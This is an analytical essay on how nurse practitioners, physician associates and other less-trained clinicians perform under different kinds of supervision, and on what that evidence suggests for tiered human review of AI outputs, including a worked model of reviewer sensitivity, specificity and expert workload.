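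The lower salaries did not save money either. Chan and Chen estimate that giving a quarter of the department's cases nationwide to nurse practitioners would add $197 million a year in medical spending. The interval runs from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million, so it is slightly uncertain whether spending would rise at all. Nurse practitioners earn about half as much as physicians, so the net cost would fall to $129 million if each one could replace a physician. It would be $29 million if they took only the least complex quarter of patients. Chan and Chen think hiring nurse practitioners may still be worth the money where the alternative is a longer wait.

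### Differences within each profession

Chan and Chen also used the roster to compare individual clinicians. They added up the cost of the visit, any hospital admission and any later preventable hospitalization, and counted clinicians with lower total costs as more productive. On average, nurse practitioners cost about 7% more per case. But within each profession, a clinician one standard deviation above the average cost over 20% more than a colleague at the average. The gap between a clinician at the 25th percentile of productivity and one at the 75th was about $900,000 a year, roughly three times the average gap between the professions.

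As a result, a randomly chosen nurse practitioner costs less than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time. Always choosing the physician from such a pair would therefore select the cheaper clinician 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The clinician with lower costs is not necessarily better for patients, because the measure includes patients' health only through the cost of hospital stays.

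The hospitals made little use of these differences. Within each profession, the more productive clinicians neither earned more nor saw sicker patients. Age, gender and training in the United States did not predict productivity. Chan called professional title "a coarse signal of productivity" in an interview with the American Medical Association (Smith, *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*).

So an organization that needs reviewers may gain more from measuring each reviewer's performance than from choosing between job titles. Emergency departments need years of records and a complex statistical model to do that. Employers of people who review AI work can do it more easily, by inserting answers with known errors and counting how many each reviewer catches.

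### What the critics said

Nursing organizations objected as soon as the first draft appeared. Brooks reports that the American Association of Nurse Practitioners said nobody could generalize from 156 nurse practitioners. Wesley Davis, then president of the American Academy of Emergency Nurse Practitioners, called the conclusions faulty, pointing out that the paper had not been peer-reviewed and that its unadjusted data did not support its findings. The Emergency Nurses Association had concerns about the method and thought the paper belittled nurses' contribution.

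Some of these objections no longer hold. The paper has since been peer reviewed. The unadjusted data do favor nurse practitioners, but their patients were healthier, so Chan and Chen didn't rely on those data. Brooks's article describes the study as covering a single emergency department, but it covered 44. Chan and Chen also repeated the analysis with 110 departments, 2.2 million visits and 491 nurse practitioners, and got similar results.

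Fierce Healthcare's *ED docs offer better care than nurse practitioners, research finds* reports that the association's president, April Kapu, also objected to "a single work setting". The objection is fair if she meant the veterans' system, where patients are 91% men with an average age of about 62 and clinicians have little financial reason to order extra tests. Chan and Chen themselves caution that the gap may be specific to emergency care.

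The Cato Institute, a think tank that wants nurse practitioners to be independent, raised the better objection that the study may show what happens when people work outside their specialty. The veterans' system does not require emergency certification, and in a survey of nurse practitioners in emergency care, 78% had certificates in family medicine. The gap in length of stay between nurse practitioners and physicians was about half as large when both had seen about 108 more cases of the same condition, but the gap in preventable hospitalizations did not narrow with experience. The objection is still open, because experience on the job is not the same as formal training in emergency care.

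### HIV treatment and surgery in Africa

Records from countries with severe shortages look more favorable to less-trained clinicians but are harder to interpret. *Non-physician clinician provided HIV treatment results in equivalent outcomes as physician-provided care* (Emdin, Chong and Millson, 2013) pooled nine African studies with 59,666 patients. Two were the South African randomized trials, STRETCH and CIPRA-SA, and six used past clinic records. The hazard ratio for death with nurses and other non-physicians is 1.05 in the abstract and 1.04 in the results section, with intervals that reach 1.26 and 1.28. Both figures are evidence against a large difference, but the death rate could still be a quarter higher with non-physicians, so "equivalent" is too strong.

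The studies behind the average also disagreed, with about three quarters of the variation in their death rates beyond what chance would produce. The hospital trials that Butler and colleagues combined showed no such excess. More than 60% of the patients came from one Ethiopian study, which compared doctors in 30 hospitals with health officers and nurses in 25 health centers. The hospitals probably saw sicker people, which would make the nurses' results look better.

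Another bias may have made the nurses' care look worse than it was. Patients in the non-physicians' care were 28% less likely at any given time to lose contact with the clinic. An HIV clinic may never learn that some of the patients who stopped coming have died, so a clinic that keeps track of more patients will record more deaths. Emdin and colleagues think retention was better mainly because the nurses often worked in small clinics near patients' homes. When nurses only continued treatment that doctors had started, retention was about the same as with doctors.

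Unlike STRETCH, most of the nine studies also didn't check who was treating the patients. If doctors started most of the treatments in other "nurse-led" clinics too, those clinics' good results are partly due to doctors.

One Ugandan study in the same review avoided the sorting problem by comparing judgments rather than outcomes. Nurses agreed with physicians 95% of the time on whether to start a patient on HIV drugs, and clinical officers did so 96% of the time. Making that decision is closer to a reviewer's job than the work studied in most of the medical evidence. However, agreement can be high because most cases are obvious, and the physicians could also be wrong.

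Records are more limited for surgery. Lassi, Cometto and colleagues (2013) pooled 53 experimental studies, mostly of nurses and midwives in rich countries, in *Quality of care provided by mid-level health workers*, a review in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*. They found few differences from doctors but rated the evidence as low or very low in quality. They also found six observational studies, all from Africa, in which clinical officers and comparable workers generally had outcomes similar to doctors'.

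In one of the six studies, from Malawi, 22 women died after 1,875 emergency obstetric operations by clinical officers, and one died after 256 operations by doctors. The death rate was three times as high with the clinical officers, but Lassi and colleagues report that the difference was not significant. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval from 0.4 to 22 times. With only one death among the doctors' patients, the study could not have shown whether surgery by clinical officers was as safe or more dangerous. In Mozambique, the odds of a haematoma, a pool of blood under the wound, were 2.2 times as high after surgery by a technician as by an obstetrician. A Tanzanian study found no difference in the deaths of mothers or babies.

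A later review, *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally* (2023), covers 40 studies from 2008 to 2022 and concludes more narrowly that non-specialists appear to be safe at common, simple operations. In poorer countries, the evidence is mostly about caesarean sections, hernia repairs and male circumcisions. Only five studies dealt with anesthesia, and their results conflicted. They can't establish that task-shifting is riskier in anesthesia than in simple operations, but the difference is plausible because a hernia repair follows much the same steps each time, while an anesthetist may have a few minutes to work out why a patient's blood pressure is falling.

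### Do the emergency departments contradict the trials?

The randomized trials mostly found that nurses did as well as doctors, while Chan and Chen found that nurses did somewhat worse. The findings on deaths don't conflict, because neither the hospital trials nor the veterans' records showed a significant difference, and the upper end of Chan and Chen's interval is only about 9% of the average death rate. The longer stays and extra consultations in the emergency departments also resemble what made nurses more expensive in some of the trials.

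The trials and the emergency department results conflict mainly on preventable hospitalizations. Detecting an effect of the size seen in the emergency departments would take more than 30,000 patients in each group, and the trials were much smaller. The nurses' patients in the trials could therefore have had more preventable hospitalizations without anyone noticing. They also may not have, and three differences between the trials and the emergency departments might explain why.

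Chan and Chen favor case mix as the explanation, suggesting that the smaller gaps among simpler patients may fit the good results from primary care. If trials found no harm merely because they left out complicated patients, the harm in the veterans' records should have been concentrated among complicated patients. That pattern appears for cost and length of stay, but the gap in preventable hospitalizations was in the less complex groups, the ones most like the patients in trials. Chan and Chen's method also measures the effect only on patients whose clinician depended on the roster, and those patients were healthier than average.

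Severity of illness has the same problem as an explanation, because nurse practitioners' patients had fewer preventable hospitalizations among the most dangerous cases. But emergency care also differs from clinic care in ways unrelated to severity. The clinician usually hasn't met the patient before, has a few hours to decide, and won't be at a follow-up visit to notice a mistake. In primary care, a nurse who misses something may catch it at a later visit. Liu, Hebert and colleagues (2020) studied 806,434 veterans who moved to another doctor or a nurse practitioner after their primary care doctor left. According to the Cato Institute, costs and outcomes were similar, and the nurse practitioners' patients had fewer hospital stays. Chan and Chen object that the two groups of patients may have differed.

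Some primary care results are less favorable. The Hospitalist reports that at the Hattiesburg Clinic in Mississippi, primary care patients of non-physicians had higher costs, and those clinicians scored worse than physicians on nine of ten quality measures, including cancer screening and vaccination. The comparison covered only one clinic and patients weren't randomly assigned, but emergencies are unlikely to explain the results.

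That leaves supervision. Nurses in most of the trials had a doctor's support or a protocol, whereas the veterans' nurse practitioners had no required supervision. They could ask for help, since the emergency departments always had to have at least one physician on duty. But their patients did no better when the physicians on duty were better, which suggests that informal help made little difference. Required supervision might have helped more, because it also covers the cases in which nobody thinks to ask. The harm among ordinary-looking patients is what one would expect if those cases were the problem.

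Some indirect evidence supports this. Chan and Chen cite a 2025 study by Currie and Zhang in which nurse practitioners and physician assistants in veterans' primary care clinics may have done no worse than physicians. Nearly all of its data come from before December 2016, when these clinicians largely had to work under supervision. But the study differs from Chan and Chen's in setting as well as supervision, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

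A 2025 study in the *Journal of Health Economics*, described by the Cato Institute, points the other way. In states that removed supervision requirements, the average hospital stay for preventable conditions became longer, which suggests that milder cases were staying out of the hospital. But removing supervision also makes it easier to get an appointment, which could outweigh slightly worse care at each visit. Chan pointed out in the interview with Smith that the effect of changing a state's rules is a different question from the effect of a given patient seeing a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor.

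Supervision is therefore the explanation that best fits where the harm occurred, but nobody has tested its effect separately from that of the setting. Chan said he would like research on whether supervision, further training or decision support narrows the gap. A trial could randomly assign nurse practitioners in the same emergency departments to work with or without a physician's sign-off, then compare preventable hospitalizations among patients who looked routine.

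## How less-trained clinicians were supervised

Most of the less-trained clinicians who did as well as doctors worked under rules that limited what they could do and specified when to involve a doctor. This kind of supervision can have six parts: a limited scope of work, a written protocol, explicit triggers for escalation, an expert within reach, sign-off and audit. The HIV nurses in STRETCH, for example, had a limited scope, a protocol and set criteria for referral. Successful programs usually combined several of these parts, so their results support the combination but provide little evidence about any single part.

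### One patient, step by step

In October 2026 the English health department began consulting on a draft protocol for physician assistants, the new name for physician associates. They are not allowed to prescribe drugs or order X-rays. The Doctors' Association UK (DAUK, 2026), a campaign group, opposes the draft, but its account is detailed enough to follow an imaginary 50-year-old woman through a family practice after she phones about a sore throat.

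A practice may limit an assistant's scope by giving them only patients whom triage has sorted as having minor ailments. Another way to set the scope is to list tasks. The Independent reported that the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, proposed a traffic light system in which associates could do green tasks alone and amber tasks under supervision, and should never do red tasks.

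A supervising general practitioner (GP) then reviews the assistant's list of patients and can take the woman off it. But the GP knows only what the woman said on the phone.

The assistant asks the patient about her symptoms and examines her. If she mentions that her throat has been sore for two months and that she has lost weight, her complaint no longer looks minor and the assistant should fetch the GP. But the assistant will do so only if they realize that those two facts matter. Other reasons to involve the GP can be recognized without medical judgment. For example, under a job description in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, patients must see a GP if they come back because the first consultation did not lead to a diagnosis and successful treatment.

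The GP has to stay on site while the assistant sees patients. In hospitals, the Royal College of Physicians (RCP) says in interim guidance that associates should take emergencies to the most senior doctor available, so they don't have to wait for their own supervisor.

If the woman needs antibiotics, the GP has to prescribe them and will therefore hear about her. But if the assistant mistakes her illness for a cold and sends her home with advice, the GP may never hear of her. Sign-off on prescriptions misses patients whose illness the assistant overlooked. Pye (2026) reports in *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients* that the draft is stricter for hospitals, where a clinical supervisor would have to make the final diagnosis. In general practice, the BMA wants a GP to supervise each patient's care as it is given.

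Audit is the last chance to find cases that a less-trained clinician should have referred to a doctor but didn't. It has to include patients who never reached a doctor, because a doctor has already checked the others. Similarly, in AI review, an expert who sees only the answers that a less-credentialed reviewer escalates will find the reviewer's false alarms but none of the problems the reviewer missed.

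### How England came to need a protocol

Physician associates have worked in England's National Health Service (NHS) since 2002, at first in very small numbers. Hospitals employed the equivalent of about 100 full-time associates in 2015 and over 1,600 in March 2025. General practices had fewer than 20 in 2015 and over 2,000 at the peak in June 2024. These figures come from *The Leng review* (Leng, 2025), the report of an independent inquiry that the health secretary ordered in November 2024.

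Employers mostly decided for themselves how to supervise physician associates. The BMA's *Physician associates in general practice* records that one contract for groups of general practices let associates be the first to see undiagnosed patients, provided the supervising GP was satisfied that supervision and governance were adequate. Leng found that arrangements varied widely. Some employers had clear escalation procedures, but others had used associates to fill gaps in doctors' rotas without making sure that supervisors had the time or skills to oversee them.

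Emily Chesterton, 30, died of a blood clot in 2022 after an associate misdiagnosed her twice. A coroner found that she would probably have lived if the associate had sent her straight to a hospital emergency unit. After another death, a coroner warned that England had no national framework for training associates, supervising them or judging their competence. Both cases appear in Bindmans' *Annex 2 to Claimants Skeleton Argument* (2025), a selection of damaging examples that lawyers compiled for a court case against how the roles were being run.

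Individual deaths don't show how often associates make fatal mistakes, and doctors miss blood clots too. But Chesterton's case illustrates the value of a rule that doesn't depend on the associate's judgment. The rule about returning patients would have sent her to a GP the second time.

### What the Leng review found

Leng's team assessed 608 papers, audits and other records and kept 24 quantitative studies of safety and effectiveness. None was randomized. Many covered a single site or a handful of associates, and few accounted for how ill the patients were or how closely the associates were supervised. One of the better-known studies compared how often emergency patients came back within a week, but it was too small to detect a change of less than 50%.

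The safety records from hospitals were contradictory. Coroners' warnings mentioned associates more often than their numbers would predict, but associates had about as many "never events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, as resident doctors, who are qualified but still in postgraduate training. In general practice there was only one coroner's report, and Leng found no compelling evidence in the research that associates there were either safe or unsafe.

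On many measures, associates performed about as well as doctors in their first two years after medical school. Leng warned that this did not make it safe to replace those doctors with associates, because the associates in the studies were supervised. Doctors also told the inquiry that supervisors regularly caught potential safety incidents. As in the trials of nurses, the outcome data therefore reflect supervised care.

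Supervisors did not always check the less-trained person more closely. In one study of emergency departments, senior doctors were less likely to review an associate's treatment plan than that of a doctor in their second year after medical school. Nobody tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The difference may be because senior doctors knew the associates better, since associates stay in a department for years while junior doctors rotate through it.

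The inquiry also surveyed 8,558 frontline staff, of whom 6,864 answered questions about physician associates and 1,694 about anesthesia associates, who have a similar role in operating rooms. The groups disagreed sharply about physician associates:

| | Physician associates | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely confident in associates' supervision | 90% | Resident doctors 7%, GPs 32%, consultants 33% |
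| Think associates in general practice should diagnose illness | 98% | 29% |
| Think associates in hospitals should diagnose illness | 94% | 14% |

These figures measure trust rather than the quality of supervision. People with strong views were probably more likely to answer, and by then colleagues were describing the debate as "toxic". Still, the answers are a reason not to rely on a lower tier's own opinion of how well it is supervised. Resident doctors may have been less confident partly because they saw arrangements fail. Some told Leng that they didn't know who was supposed to sign off associates' work and had ended up doing it informally themselves, although it was a senior doctor's job.

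Of the doctors who currently supervised anesthesia associates, 62% were very or extremely confident that the associates had enough supervision, compared with 21% of respondents who used to supervise them and 19% of those who never had. Current supervisors may be more confident because they know best how well the system works, but those who lost confidence in it may also have stopped supervising.

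A more basic difficulty for any tiered system is that people often have to recognize that a case is complex before they know to escalate it. Leng's report describes how the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors and now associates, compared what it expects of new graduates in each profession. The expectations for associates put much more emphasis on knowing when to escalate. The two sets of expectations differed most in a few areas, including recognizing complexity and uncertainty. Newly qualified associates performed similarly to new doctors in several areas but were significantly weaker at diagnosis.

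A list of triggers therefore matters, but it can't be enough. A protocol can require an associate to call a doctor about weight loss, but it can't list every combination of ordinary symptoms that should cause concern. The unsupervised nurse practitioners in American veterans' hospitals had the same trouble with patients who looked routine.

### Diagnosed and undiagnosed patients

In a rapid review published in July 2025, Nicola Cooper and colleagues at the University of Nottingham examined 40 studies from wealthy countries that compared physician associates with doctors. According to BMJ Group, which published the review, associates were safe and effective under direct supervision when their patients already had a diagnosis, or when they did procedures they were highly trained in. The researchers found too little evidence to support letting associates assess undiagnosed patients under indirect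 supervision, which is roughly what many were doing in general practice.

The advice is sensible, but those two situations differ in both the patients and the supervision, so comparing them can't establish which matters more. Associates might be safe with undiagnosed patients if a doctor also examined each one. They might also be safe following up diagnosed patients with a doctor available by phone. An organization short of experts would most want to know whether the second arrangement is safe, because it takes less of the experts' time.

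Only four of the 40 studies were British. Most were American analyses of routine records. These analyses did not always adjust for differences between patients, and they have the same weaknesses as the observational studies of nurses.

Greenhalgh and McKee (2025), in *Physician associates and anaesthetic associates in UK*, looked only at British research since 2015. They found 52 papers, of which 29 met a minimum standard. None examined safety incidents, and they warned against treating the absence of recorded incidents as evidence of safety. Only one study had a doctor assess associates' competence by watching them work, and it covered four associates.

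McKee has since signed a public letter, DAUK's *Senior physicians call on the RCP to uphold its 2024 EGM mandate* (2026), which urges the Royal College of Physicians to reject the October draft. McKee has therefore taken a side in the dispute, but the reasoning behind the warning doesn't depend on that side and would apply equally to evidence against associates.

Findings about the quality of clinicians' work can depend on what researchers examine. *The National and International Research Literature on Physician Associates and Anaesthesia Associates* (Boaz, Kessler and Semkina, 2025) describes an English study in which GPs reviewed the records of patients who had returned to their general practice within two weeks. The GPs judged the first consultation appropriate in 80% of the physician associates' records but only 50% of the GPs' records. Yet when the researchers compared consultations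 on video, the associates' were of lower quality than the GPs', according to Leng's summary. Perhaps associates write fuller notes. An audit of written records can favor the person who documents best, and a record contains only what its author noticed. An expert who audits an AI's work from the AI's own explanation faces the same limitation.

Boaz and colleagues reviewed the literature for Leng's inquiry. Many of the general practice studies they covered described supervision as critical, but few had examined whether it changed the results. Research from poorer countries has similar gaps. In 2017 Ashengo, Skeels and colleagues, in *Bridging the human resource gap in surgical and anesthesia care*, reviewed 40 articles on surgery and anesthesia provided by non-specialists in 39 countries. Most governments recognized these workers, but very few officially included surgery or anesthesia in their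 scope of practice.

In Mozambique and Malawi, trained non-specialists performed over 90% of major operations in district hospitals, with outcomes similar to specialists' in the studies that Ashengo and colleagues cite. Months or years of surgical training may therefore make up for having few written rules. District hospitals without a surgeon also cannot provide direct supervision by one, so better training before clinicians start work may be the safest option available.

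### What has changed since the review

Leng found no convincing reason either to abolish the physician associate role or to leave it unchanged. Her main recommendations were to rename physician associates "physician assistants", to distinguish them from doctors by their clothing and badges, and to stop them from seeing undiagnosed patients except under national protocols. She also recommended that new assistants work in hospitals for at least two years before moving to general practice or mental health, and that each have a named doctor as line manager, within a team led by a senior clinician.

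Some of the changes concern information about who provides care. Relatives of patients who died told Leng they would have sought further help if they had known no doctor was involved. A clear job title therefore lets patients and families escalate a case themselves. Leng also wanted safety systems to record the staff group involved in each incident, which would make a national audit possible.

Leng also suggested that assistants with extra certified training might eventually prescribe drugs and order some scans, which would loosen doctors' control. Patients dislike waiting for a doctor to sign a prescription, but the request for a signature is one of the few times a doctor hears about the case.

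Lincolnshire LMC's *Physician Assistants* noted that the government accepted all 18 recommendations. NHS England, which ran the health service, at first advised employers to withdraw physician associates from triage and from seeing undiagnosed patients in emergency departments and general practice, according to SSLMCs, which represents GPs. In August 2025, Pulse's *NHSE FAQ waters down physician associate review actions for GP practices* reported that new guidance seemed to soften this advice. NHS England (2025) described an exception for adults with minor ailments, whom associates could see after triage and within protocols agreed by the colleges for emergency doctors and GPs.

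The October 2026 draft builds on that exception and would let assistants assess undiagnosed patients in hospitals and emergency departments, and limited groups of them in general practice. DAUK's co-chair, Matt Kneale, objected that nobody can know at triage which apparently minor complaints are caused by serious disease. DAUK also dislikes how much the draft leaves to each supervisor's confidence in an assistant, and points out that the final protocol will be advisory.

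Kneale's objection is persuasive for family practice, where the assistant may be the only person who examines the patient. It is weaker for hospitals if the supervisor actually makes every final diagnosis. That depends on whether the supervisor sees the patient or merely agrees with the assistant's summary, since a summary that leaves out the weight loss would mislead a consultant as easily as anyone else.

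Waters (2026) reported in *PAs' work in radiology defined in draft guidance by college* that the radiologists' college proposed in November that assistants in its field should neither manage undiagnosed patients nor refer anyone for imaging. The draft had not settled the matter by December 4, when the consultation was still open and the health department was refusing to name the 84 organizations it had approached, according to Pye (2026) in *PA consultation 'lacks transparency' as stakeholders remain unpublished, says BMA*.

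### What supervision costs the expert

In English general practice, an associate typically has 15 minutes for each patient and a GP has 10, so in an hour an associate can see four patients and a GP six. If the GP spends five minutes checking each of the associate's patients, the checks take 20 minutes, in which the GP could have seen two patients. The practice then gains two consultations an hour instead of four. If each check takes ten minutes, it gains none.

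The October draft would let one hospital supervisor oversee up to three assistants. At the family practice's pace, with five minutes a patient, the checks alone would fill the supervisor's whole hour. Supervisors will probably spend less time on each patient, which saves money but makes the supervision less direct.

Leng found that economic analyses usually count salaries but leave out the cost of supervision. A Dutch study of hospital wards compared total costs as well as staff costs. Staff costs per patient were lower on wards with physician associates, but total costs did not differ because patients on the other wards had shorter stays. Leng judged that nobody could yet say whether associates were cost-effective in England.

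Doctors recognise the burden of supervision. When the RCP consulted on its draft guidance, only 48% of respondents agreed that it would support safe and effective supervision, and many raised the time supervision would take (RCP, in its analysis of the responses). In guidance reported by Pulse, the BMA tells practices to count supervisors' time when deciding whether to employ an associate.

The shortage of senior doctors also creates pressure to let less senior doctors supervise. The October draft would allow doctors in their fourth year of specialist training to supervise assistants from day to day. But under the RCP's interim guidance for hospital medicine, resident doctors must not be responsible for associates' clinical supervision. A supervisor who is still learning may miss the same unusual cases as the assistant.

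Supervision can also affect how doctors learn. In a DAUK survey of more than 680 doctors, 72.6% said working with associates had reduced their training opportunities. DAUK is a campaign group, so its survey is likely to have attracted unhappy doctors. Leng heard that some residents had lost hands-on practice to associates, while others had more time for operations and clinics because associates did the paperwork.

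### How many cases one expert can supervise

Anesthesia offers the best evidence on how many cases one expert can supervise at once. In the United States, one anesthesiologist often directs anesthesia for several overlapping operations while a nurse anesthetist or trainee stays with each patient. In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, Burns, Saager and colleagues (2022) matched similar patients from 23 American hospitals and compared their outcomes at different staffing ratios, using data from 578,815 operations between 2010 and 2017.

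| Operations per anesthesiologist, on average | Patients who died or had a major complication | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| More than one, up to two | 5.06% | 1 (comparison group) |
| More than two, up to three | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) |
| More than three, up to four | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |

About two more patients per 1,000 were harmed in the middle group, and about seven more per 1,000 in the busiest one. Most patients did equally well at every ratio, so a hospital manager could watch many operations at four to one without noticing a problem. But a large hospital system would have hundreds more complications or deaths for every 100,000 operations.

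Burns and colleagues did not assign the ratios at random. Hospitals may have anesthesiologists cover more operations at once on days when other staff are also busy, which would make high ratios look more harmful than they are. Schedulers may also give the safest operations to the anesthesiologists who are covering the most, which would hide some of the harm if matching did not fully correct for it. Harm rose with each step up in the ratio, which is consistent with attention mattering but does not prove that it did.

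English hospitals have mostly had one consultant supervise two anesthesia associates. In one 2017 audit that Leng cites, the consultant had to intervene in fewer than 1% of cases. But such audits were small, came mainly from supportive hospitals and probably covered lower-risk patients. A low intervention rate can also mean that associates or consultants failed to notice problems. Leng's figures show more never events per full-time anesthesia associate than per resident anesthetist, though the numbers were small.

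Review of AI work could run into the same limit. If an expert goes from supervising two reviewers to supervising eight, each reviewer may still report that the expert is "available", even though the expert has far less time to think about each escalated case.

### How seldom anyone has randomized supervision

None of the evidence on physician associates in England comes from a trial that assigned them to closer or looser supervision. Most trials of nurses randomized patients to a whole arrangement, including its training, protocol and doctor. The Cochrane hospital review found no difference by nurses' level of responsibility, but those levels were not randomly assigned.

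Two American trials randomized supervision, but of trainee doctors rather than less-credentialed staff. *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin et al., 2013) compared nights with a senior specialist in the hospital to nights when trainees could reach one by telephone. Among 1,598 patients, neither deaths nor length of stay differed significantly.

In *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education* (2018), Finn and colleagues asked 22 senior doctors to alternate between joining trainees' daily rounds and only being available. Trainees' teams made 91 errors per 1,000 patient-days when the senior doctor joined rounds and 108 when the doctor did not. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The most junior trainees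 spoke less when a senior doctor was there, and trainees felt less independent.

These results suggest that direct supervision adds less than people expect when the supervised clinician has a full medical education and can easily call for help. They don't justify giving the same freedom to someone with two years of training, who may not know when to call. Organizations that review AI work could test this more cheaply than hospitals can, by having reviewers check answers with known errors under different rules for escalation and sign-off, then comparing the results.

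## A model of when tiered review saves expert time

A lower tier of reviewers saves expert time if it settles most AI outputs on its own, but it keeps the work safe only if it escalates nearly all the flawed ones. These aims conflict, since a reviewer who escalates everything is as safe as the expert but saves no time. How well a reviewer can do both depends on the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, how many outputs are flawed, and how long the expert needs for each escalated output. Medical trials seldom measured these things because they recorded patient outcomes rather than correct and incorrect escalations. Economists have a model of how work moves up a hierarchy, but it needs some changes to fit review.

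### Why organizations pass up only the hard problems

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) offers an explanation of why firms have layers. Teaching everybody everything is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance who can solve a given problem. A firm can address both difficulties by teaching production workers to solve the common problems and letting them pass the rest to specialists. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of his own job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of later work, notes that an expert can apply the same knowledge any number of times but has only so many hours in which to do it.

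*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) includes a two-layer version of the model. Workers can solve a share z of their problems and take the rest to an expert. Each request takes the expert a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a problem, whether or not the expert knows the answer. A team of n workers therefore takes up h × n × (1 − z) of the expert's time, and the expert is fully occupied when n = 1/(h(1 − z)).

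Suppose, for illustration, that workers can solve 80% of problems and that answering a worker's request for help takes an expert a tenth as long as attempting a new problem. One expert can then support 50 workers. If the expert can solve 95% of problems, the team will solve about 47 in the time the expert would have needed to attempt one alone. If the workers could solve 90% of problems, the expert could support 100 of them.

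How much expert time tiered review saves depends largely on how quickly the expert can answer requests. In the standard model, the problems that reach the expert are harder than average because workers have already dealt with the easy ones. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *The Turing Valley*, point out that the hierarchy is still worthwhile because answering a request takes less time than starting a new problem. A lawyer who receives a contract with one doubtful clause marked may need two minutes. If the note only reads "something seems off", the lawyer may have to read the whole contract, in which case the first review saved no expert time on it.

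*The Turing Valley* also identifies a benefit that doesn't depend on quick requests. When humans and AI are good at different things, an AI that tries problems first can solve some that the human couldn't have, so the human wastes less time on them. The effect can reverse if the AI mostly removes problems the human would have solved. In review, the equivalent benefit comes from removing sound outputs, so that a larger share of what the expert reads is flawed.

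In Ide and Talamàs's earlier paper, firms can use AI in either layer. An AI can do the workers' job while a human handles the exceptions, or it can act as a "co-pilot" that advises human workers. Tiered review of AI outputs combines both uses. One AI does the work, and the same AI or another advises the person who checks it.

But these models leave out the main difficulty of checking. A worker who fails to solve a problem can see that it is still unsolved, and so asks for help. A reviewer who overlooks a flaw in a finished answer has no such signal, and so doesn't send the answer to the expert.

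*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) extends Garicano's model to AI whose mistakes look like correct answers. Somebody has to spend time finding and correcting the mistakes, and workers can do that only for problems within their own knowledge. When AI takes over the workers' tasks, the firm does best with fewer but more skilled workers, who can check the AI reliably and escalate less often. When AI helps workers with their own tasks, or helps experts answer requests, the firm can hire workers who know less.

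This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to staff the lower tier cheaply, because checking an AI's finished work is closest to the case that calls for more skill. The result is theoretical, and an organization with no skilled people to hire can't act on it, but it is a good reason not to assume that AI support generally lowers the training people need. Xu and colleagues also find that as AI improves, each expert at first supports fewer workers, and only later more. A firm that cut its senior staff as soon as it adopted AI could therefore run short of them.

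### One thousand outputs

A small calculation with illustrative figures shows how the lower tier's mistakes add up. An AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed, and an expert catches 90% of the flawed outputs they read. If the expert reads everything, 10 flawed outputs get through.

In the tiered version, a less-credentialed reviewer with AI support screens the outputs before the expert, with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The reviewer escalates 80 of the 100 flawed outputs and, by mistake, 180 of the 900 sound ones. The expert reads these 260 outputs and catches 72 of the 80 flaws. In total, 28 flaws get through, 20 missed by the reviewer and 8 by the expert. The expert reads 74% fewer outputs than when reviewing everything, but nearly three times as many flaws get through.

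More generally, suppose a share p of N outputs is flawed, the first reviewer has sensitivity s and specificity c, and the expert catches a share e of the flawed outputs they read. The expert then reads N × [ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)] outputs, and N × p × (1 − se) flawed outputs get through. The table applies these formulas to several changes in the example.

| Illustrative case | Outputs the expert reads | Flaws that get through | Flaws that get through if the expert reads everything |
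|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 260 | 28 | 10 |
| AI support blind to half the flaws | 240 | 46 | 10 |
| Only 10 outputs flawed | 206 | about 3 | 1 |
| Four times the volume | 1,040 | 112 | 40 |
| Starting case plus a 10% audit | 334 | about 26 | 10 |

Hiring a better expert would not help much in the starting case. Even an expert who caught every flaw in the escalated outputs would miss the 20 flaws that the reviewer did not escalate. The reviewer's sensitivity matters more. If the organization accepted five extra misses, as in a non-inferiority trial with a fixed margin, the reviewer would need a sensitivity of about 94%.

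Even with 28 misses, the lower tier is a large improvement if the alternative is an expert who has time for only 260 outputs and picks them at random. That expert will read about 26 flawed outputs and catch 23, so 77 flaws will get through.

Tiered review also saves only expert time, since the reviewers still have to read all 1,000 outputs. That saving shrinks if escalated outputs take the expert longer than average to review, and it disappears if they take about 3.8 times as long as average.

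#### Shared blind spots

In the starting case, the reviewer is equally likely to catch any flaw. Suppose instead that the AI support can't detect half of the flaws, perhaps because it tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that produced the outputs, which often happens even when the two are different models. The reviewer catches 90% of the flaws that the AI support can detect. For the rest, the AI support reports no problem and the reviewer mostly believes it, so the reviewer catches only 30%. Now 46 flaws get through, including about 36 that the AI support can't detect.

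The expert would have no reason to notice, since slightly fewer outputs arrive than before. Testing the reviewers might not reveal the problem either. If a manager planted only visible errors, the reviewers would catch 90%, and the manager would expect 19 flaws to get through, fewer than half the true number.

In this arrangement, it is less of a worry if the reviewer and the expert make the same mistakes. A flaw gets through if either of them misses it, so the number of flaws that get through doesn't rise when both miss the same one. The danger is that the AI support will make the same mistakes as the AI whose work it is checking.

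#### Rare flaws

If the AI improves until only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are flawed, the number of flaws falls by nine tenths, but the expert's work falls by only about a fifth, from 260 outputs to 206. Most of the escalated outputs were already false alarms, and now 198 of the 206 are. The expert finds about seven flaws, or one in every 29 outputs read, compared with more than one in four before.

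Once the AI is good, the expert time a tiered system uses therefore depends mostly on the reviewer's specificity. A reviewer with a specificity of 95% would escalate about 58 outputs instead of 206. Reviewers can raise their specificity most easily by escalating less readily, but they will then usually miss more flaws. Better training or AI support could raise specificity and also help reviewers catch more flaws.

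#### An audit of what the reviewer let through

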